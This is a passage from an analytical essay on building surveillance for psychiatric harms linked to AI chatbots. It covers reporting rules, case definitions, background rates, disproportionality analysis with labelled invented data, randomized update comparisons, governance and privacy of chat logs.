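| What prompted the report | To test for publicity | Reporter |
| Consent to share chat logs | To check the account against the conversations | User |

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) also includes the model's name and version in its reporting template. Au Yeung and colleagues propose that psychiatrists take a "technological history", which covers most of the fields above. It also covers whether the person used text or voice, how attached they were to the chatbot, and whether its answers influenced important decisions.

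Companies need a different rule, because their detectors flag far more people than any agency could investigate. If OpenAI's October 2025 percentage still holds, about 1.35 million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Filing a report for each of them every week would produce more reports in 20 weeks than the 26.3 million in FAERS.

*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) recommends compulsory reports for narrowly defined, severe events and voluntary reports for the rest. For chatbots, the compulsory part could cover every death, suicide attempt or psychiatric admission that a company learns of, whether or not it accepts blame. Companies could also supply a random sample of borderline cases. Sampling one in every 1,000 users flagged for suicidal planning would give clinicians about 1,350 cases a week to read.

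Borderline cases are worth reading because they are much more common than injuries. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A chatbot that gives a suicidal user bad advice has failed in the same way whether or not the user acts on it.

### Deciding which reports are cases

Au Yeung and colleagues warn that people use "AI psychosis" for mania without psychotic symptoms, for emotional dependence and even for ordinary heavy use. They recommend agreeing on a definition through a Delphi process, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see the group's answers between them. The panel would include psychiatrists, AI researchers and people who have had such an episode.

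The case definition should describe the illness without mentioning the chatbot. If a case is "a delusion caused by a chatbot", non-users cannot be cases, so researchers cannot compare the count with the background rate. Delusions, mania, suicidal crisis and compulsive use would each need their own criteria. *Digital Adverse Events* offers a neutral name for harms that follow the use of a digital system, without assuming that the system caused them. But the paper would also classify each event by its "presumed mechanism", which requires a guess about the cause. Coders should record that guess in a separate field.

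Reviewers could then grade each report by its evidence:

- Confirmed: a clinician diagnosed the episode, and chat logs or company records show the person's use.
- Probable: the diagnosis or the record of use is available, but not both.
- Possible: only the reporter's account is available.

Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a failure that harms several people separately counts as one incident or many. A surveillance system should count each episode of illness in one person as a case. If an update harms 1,000 people, the system should record 1,000 cases and link them to one model version.

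The 31-year-old could enter the system four times, through his sister, his psychiatrist, the company and a newspaper story. Software could match reports on age, sex, region, product and admission date. More reliably, the reporting centre could turn the account's email address into a code, using a secret key that only it holds. The same address always gives the same code, so the centre could find matches without storing the address. Staff should merge matching reports but keep the details of each, since the sister may describe a loss of insight that her brother might not report.

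### Judging the cause of one case

Doctors often look at what happens when a patient stops taking a drug and then starts again. If a rash fades and then returns, the drug is a likely cause. Au Yeung and colleagues include the patient's response to periods without the chatbot in their technological history. This response is worth recording, but it will rarely be enough to establish whether the chatbot caused the harm.

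When the man entered hospital, he lost access to the chatbot, slept for the first time in days and began antipsychotic medication. He was better by May, and any of these changes could explain his improvement. If he had stayed deluded, that would not have ruled out the chatbot as a cause, because a delusion can outlast whatever started it. A relapse after he resumed using the chatbot would also be ambiguous, since the chatbot might have caused it or he might have gone back because he was already relapsing. Doctors could not ethically ask him to resume use as a test, and this test is impossible after a suicide.

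A dated log can show the order of events, which is usually better evidence. For example, it matters whether a user was writing at four in the morning before or after the belief appeared. Reviewers should look for evidence against the chatbot's involvement as carefully as for evidence of it. If the user had told his sister about the belief in January and first opened the app in February, the chatbot did not start the delusion, though it may have made it worse.

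### How many cases to expect

Even perfect case reviews would not show whether chatbots had increased the number of people who fall ill, unless that number could be compared with how many would be expected to fall ill without chatbots. International reviews estimate roughly 27 new cases of psychotic disorders per 100,000 people a year, and the World Health Organization estimates about 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year globally. The table applies these rates to 900 million users, assuming that chatbots have no effect.

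| | Rate per 100,000 a year | Expected cases a year | Expected cases a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| First psychotic disorder | 27 | 243,000 | 4,700 |
| Suicide | 9 | 81,000 | 1,600 |

If only 1% of the psychotic episodes led to a report, the system would receive about 2,400 reports a year. That is ten times the number of responses the Human Line Project's website received in six months, but it would not be evidence of harm.

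The expected numbers are also uncertain. Both rates vary several-fold between countries, and psychosis often begins in early adulthood, when people may be especially likely to use chatbots. Suppose the estimate of 243,000 could be wrong by 20% in either direction, giving a range of 194,000 to 292,000. If chatbots increased psychosis by 10%, they would make another 24,000 people ill each year, but the total of 267,000 would still fall within the range expected without chatbots.

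The RotaShield investigators kept their expected number small by counting only the week after each dose. Investigators of chatbots could do something similar by counting only periods of very heavy use. Suppose that 0.1% of users, or 900,000 people, each have one three-week spell in a year when they spend more than five hours a day with a chatbot:

900,000 × 27/100,000 × 3/52 ≈ 14 expected cases

Fifty confirmed cases during those spells would stand out clearly. They would be a signal rather than proof that chatbots caused the illness, because early psychosis may itself lead someone to use a chatbot heavily. Still, investigators could examine the logs of 50 people, but not of 243,000. The calculation requires knowing how many people have such spells, which only the companies can count.

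### Reporting ratios for chatbots

Disproportionality analysis needs no count of users, which makes it appealing for chatbots. The next table uses invented data to show a year of reports to a chatbot database, in which one product, Alder, accounts for 80% of the total. The analysis tests whether a smaller product, Birch, has too many reports of delusions.

| Invented data | Delusions | Other complaints | Total |
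|---|---|---|---|
| Birch | 60 | 340 | 400 |
| All other chatbots | 2,480 | 7,120 | 9,600 |
| (Alder alone) | (2,400) | (5,600) | (8,000) |

Birch's reporting odds ratio is (60/340)/(2,480/7,120) ≈ 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.67). Birch seems to have about half as many reports of delusions as expected, which makes it look unusually safe. Without Alder, the comparison group has 80 reports of delusions and 1,520 others. Birch's ratio then rises to 3.4 (2.4 to 4.8), and the same 60 reports make it look unusually dangerous.

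ChatGPT accounts for about two-thirds of the Human Line Project's reports, which puts it in a position close to Alder's. Analysts should publish both results and find out whether the dominant product has so many reports of delusions because of the product itself or because of news coverage.

A chatbot database would also lack the reports of minor problems that are common in a drug database. Patients and doctors report nausea and headaches, which gives analysts a baseline for spotting rarer reactions. Few people would fill in a government form about a minor chatbot problem such as a bad recipe. Suppose two products each have a million users and 50 reports of delusions. The first has a link to the form on every page, which brings in 950 minor complaints. The second has no link and receives 50 minor complaints. The ratio of delusion reports to minor complaints is (50/50)/(50/950) = 19 times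 as high for the second product, although both products have the same rate of reported delusions per user.

If the database accepted only serious psychological harms, it would miss a chatbot that doubled delusions, mania and suicidal crises alike, because every number in the chatbot's row would double and its ratio would not change. The companies' customer support records could supply minor complaints for comparison, if every company sorted them the same way.

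Frequent updates leave too few reports about each version. If Birch's model changed every month, each version would receive about 33 reports, five of them about delusions. A version that doubled the reports of delusions to ten would have a ratio of 2.0 compared with the other eleven. The confidence interval would run from 0.9 to 4.3, so this would not count as a signal. Late reports would weaken the result further, because if half of the people harmed by one version named the next version in their reports, the excess would be split between two months. The form should therefore ask for the dates of the conversations and leave the company to identify the version. Analysts could also group versions that share a feature, such as memory or a training method.

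Cutroneo and colleagues advise analysts to start with the full database and then test the result against narrower comparison groups. For a companion chatbot, a sensible group would be other companion chatbots, whose users also want friendship or romance. For a new version of a general chatbot, it would be the previous version. Neither comparison is completely fair. For example, people who switch to a new version first may differ from those who wait.

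To check for the effect of publicity, analysts could repeat the calculation using only reports that arrived before a major news story. They could also compare what people said prompted their reports. If most people who reported delusions with Birch had just seen a documentary about it, analysts should check when the episodes began. Dated logs showing delusions before the broadcast would still count as evidence.

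Even with these precautions, disproportionality would have a modest role. Cutroneo and colleagues consider it best suited to events that are rare and often caused by drugs, and recommend health records for events that are common in the population. Psychosis and suicide have many other causes, so the ratios would mainly help staff decide which reports to read first. Staff should never use them to rank chatbots by safety.

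### Comparing early and late users of an update

A company can avoid the problem of who chooses to report by comparing its own users. Companies often release an update gradually, and they could turn the delay into an experiment:

1. The company selects accounts at random. Half receive the new version at once, and the other half keep the old one for six weeks.
2. It applies the same detector to both groups, starting several weeks before the update, when their rates should match.
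3. It compares the groups during the six weeks when only one has the new version.
4. When the late group switches, its rate should change in the same direction. If it doesn't, the first difference may have been chance.

The choice must be random, because volunteers and paying subscribers may use the chatbot more than others. The delay must be long enough for harm to develop. Brooks's delusion lasted three weeks, so a delay of a few days would miss many similar cases.

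The number of users needed depends on how rare the outcome is. Suppose 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and the company wants to detect a rise of a tenth, to 0.077%. The usual formula for the size of each group is:

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p)/d²

Here p is the old rate, 0.0007, and d is the difference, 0.00007. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance level of 5%, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size. The formula gives about 2.2 million users per group. It uses the old rate for both groups, and allowing for the slightly greater random variation at the higher rate raises the result to about 2.4 million.

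False alarms increase the required sample size further. With the detector described earlier, which finds 90% of cases and wrongly flags one in 1,000 other users, each group would need about 6.6 million people. ChatGPT has many times more users than such a study would need, but no university could recruit that many people.

The next table gives the numbers for one week of observation, calculated with the more exact formula and assuming no false alarms. The weekly rates for the two illnesses are the annual background rates above divided by 52.

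| Outcome | Weekly rate | Users per group to detect a 10% rise | Users per group to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of psychosis or mania in messages | 0.07% | 2.4 million | 34,000 |
| First psychotic disorder | 0.0005% | 320 million | 4.5 million |
| Suicide | 0.0002% | 950 million | 14 million |

No company could detect a 10% rise in suicides in a single week, because the two comparison groups together would need more people than ChatGPT has users. A six-week study would need fewer people, but still about 160 million per group. Smaller services could detect less. Character.AI had 45 million monthly users in 2025, according to Mengesha and colleagues, which is enough to detect a 10% rise in signs of psychosis but not in diagnoses.

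Signs in messages are therefore the only practical outcome to measure for small changes, but they can increase without any increase in illness. For example, a warmer chatbot might encourage users to confide suicidal thoughts that they already had. To check for this, clinicians could read a sample of flagged conversations without knowing which version each user had. The company could also invite randomly chosen users from both groups to complete the same questionnaire about their sleep, mood and beliefs.

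OpenAI already tests new versions on randomly chosen users to see whether they come back more often. Measuring distress in the same test exposes nobody to extra risk, though some people will object that the experiment may expose users to harm without their consent. The delay also protects the late group if the update turns out to be dangerous. Before the test begins, an outside committee should set a threshold for stopping that accounts for repeated checks, because ten weekly checks on separate data, each at the 5% level, would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. According to Gailmard and colleagues, the Vaccine Safety Datalink shows the value of analysing data as they arrive.

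The comparison can also capture benefits, which voluntary reports almost never do. Someone who is talked out of suicide by a chatbot has no reason to contact a regulator. Dohnány and colleagues cite studies in which some users described less suicidal thinking, and Mengesha and colleagues say that a full analysis should subtract any harm that AI prevents. If an update led 10 users to attempt suicide and kept 12 others from doing so, a reporting system would find up to 10 cases and none of the 12. A large enough comparison that counted all suicide attempts in both groups would find two fewer with the new version. Regulators would still want to know about the 10, since a better update might prevent those as well.

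This kind of study shows whether one version of a chatbot is more harmful than another, but not whether chatbots in general cause psychosis, because both groups use chatbots. Investigators would still need case-control studies in hospitals to answer that question.

### Who would run it

Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems work both for learning from incidents and for punishing the people responsible, because fear of punishment discourages reports. American aviation keeps the two separate. Pilots and other staff report safety problems to NASA, which does not regulate airlines, and the aviation regulator cannot use the reports against them, with some exceptions. The scheme has received more than 2 million reports since 1975. NASA runs a similar scheme for railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. A voluntary scheme for AI companies would probably do no better than the railway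 one, because they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical data.

A public health body with no power to issue fines could collect voluntary reports and borderline cases, while a regulator enforced compulsory reporting. The health body would also need a legal right to basic exposure data from every large chatbot company, including weekly users and hours of use for each model version. Without that right, it would lack the denominator needed to calculate rates of harm, as most drug databases do.

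Gailmard and colleagues prefer to extend existing systems where possible, so that companies don't have to report the same event to several agencies. In Britain the MHRA is the obvious candidate, because its staff already know how to code reports, find duplicates and review signals, but it would need to hire people who understand how the models work. The United States has no single obvious agency to collect chatbot reports. Reporting there could become as fragmented as it is for cybersecurity, which has at least 45 reporting requirements spread over 22 federal agencies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends a common framework for AI incidents and an independent board to investigate the most significant ones.

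The law should leave companies little room to decide which cases to report. Wei and Heim describe American data-breach laws that exempted encrypted data. Companies then failed to report breaches in which thieves had also stolen the encryption key. When states closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13%. A rule that let chatbot companies leave out cases they considered unrelated to their product would create a similar loophole.

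*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that reporting is a fairly cheap form of regulation because companies bear a cost only when something goes wrong. That is true of individual reports, but the active studies would have ongoing costs for permanent staff and secure computers. A levy based on each company's number of users could pay for them.

### Protecting companies that look for harm

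Honest measurement can damage a company's reputation, because a better detector finds more distress. The health body could reduce this risk by testing every company's detector on the same set of conversations, which clinicians would write and label. If the detectors raised no false alarms, dividing each company's reported rate by its detector's sensitivity would make the rates comparable. The correction would be less accurate in practice, since real users write in more languages and with more euphemisms than any test set could cover. Moore and colleagues also recommend caution about any percentage based on a language model's labels.

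Detectors will also miss some kinds of harm altogether. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of faults in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those were mostly technical failures, and a delusion that a user never mentions is probably harder to detect than a broken server. A surveillance system would therefore still need reports from relatives and doctors, even if its detectors were good.

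The fear of lawsuits also deters reporting. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Wei and Heim also warn that companies may keep fewer records when they expect to be sued. Lawmakers could stop courts from using the report itself as evidence but leave the underlying chat logs available to an injured user or a bereaved family. They could also set a minimum period for keeping the data behind each report, so that a company could not avoid liability by deleting it.

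### Private conversations

The most serious objection to surveillance is that some people would stop asking chatbots for mental health advice if they thought officials might read their messages, and they might not turn to a person instead. People tell chatbots things they tell nobody else. Most of the young Americans who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody.

Most surveillance doesn't require officials to read conversations. As in Sentinel, the health body could send the same analysis program to every company, which would run it on its own servers and return only totals. The body could withhold any total below, say, ten people to avoid identifying anyone. Companies already scan conversations for signs of crisis, so this would add little intrusion, though it would make people more aware of the scanning.

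Investigators need full logs to judge individual cases, and removing names protects people only partly. Three weeks of conversation might mention the man's job, his street and his sister's illness, and Sidhu and colleagues note that such data can sometimes be traced back to a person even after companies replace the names. The Human Line Project removed identifiers from the logs it gave Moore and colleagues, who still decided not to publish them in full. A surveillance system for chatbots should go further and let only approved investigators read logs, on a secure computer, and the law should ban passing them to police, employers or insurers without a court order. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), no dedicated, secure infrastructure yet exists for detailed incident reports, so somebody would have to build it first.

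Consent is difficult because some of the people affected no longer recognize that they are ill. The man's sister should be able to ask the company to preserve his logs, but not to read them. The logs would stay locked until he recovered and decided what to do with them. If he died, a coroner could open them. Au Yeung and colleagues compare secure logging to an aircraft's flight recorder, which investigators use after an accident, but add that it has to be balanced against privacy. Deleting logs on a fixed date would help protect privacy, because a company cannot leak conversations it no longer has.

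A company may also fail before anyone investigates a case. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In December a bidder won its platform at auction, subject to court approval. The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), says user data will move with the platform, except for that of users under 18. The law should require any buyer to take over the duty to preserve logs in open cases, and forbid the buyer from using those logs for advertising or training. If there is no buyer, or the sale leaves out some of those logs, an independent custodian should keep them encrypted and delete the rest. Companies would have to pay for the custodian in advance, because a bankrupt company could not.

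### Publishing the numbers

Secrecy would protect companies and leave outside researchers dependent on news stories again, but raw counts would cause needless alarm. Warnings like those on the American drug and vaccine databases are easy to ignore. A better approach is to put the context in the same row as the count, so that anyone who copies the number has the context beside it. An invented entry for Alder might look like this:

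| Alder, July to September | |
|---|---|
| Reports of delusions | 600 |
| People, after removing duplicates | 430 |
| Confirmed or probable cases | 180 |
| Cases with chat logs | 70 |
| Reports received after a television documentary on 9 August | 480 |
| Users | 300 million |
| First psychotic disorders expected among users without any effect of chatbots | About 20,000 |

A newspaper could still run the headline "600 driven mad by chatbot", but readers could easily check the claim. Researchers would see that most of the reports followed the documentary, and that the 180 cases were under 1% of the cases expected anyway. Neither fact would rule out harm from Alder, because most real cases never reach the system. An investigation would best start with the 120 reports from before the documentary and the 70 cases with logs.

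The health body should also publish how each investigation ended and how long it took, even if it found nothing. Moore and colleagues want companies to publish their safety experiments whatever the result. Companies should do the same for comparisons of early and late users, and register each one before it starts. Otherwise a company could run ten comparisons and announce only the one that made its update look safe.
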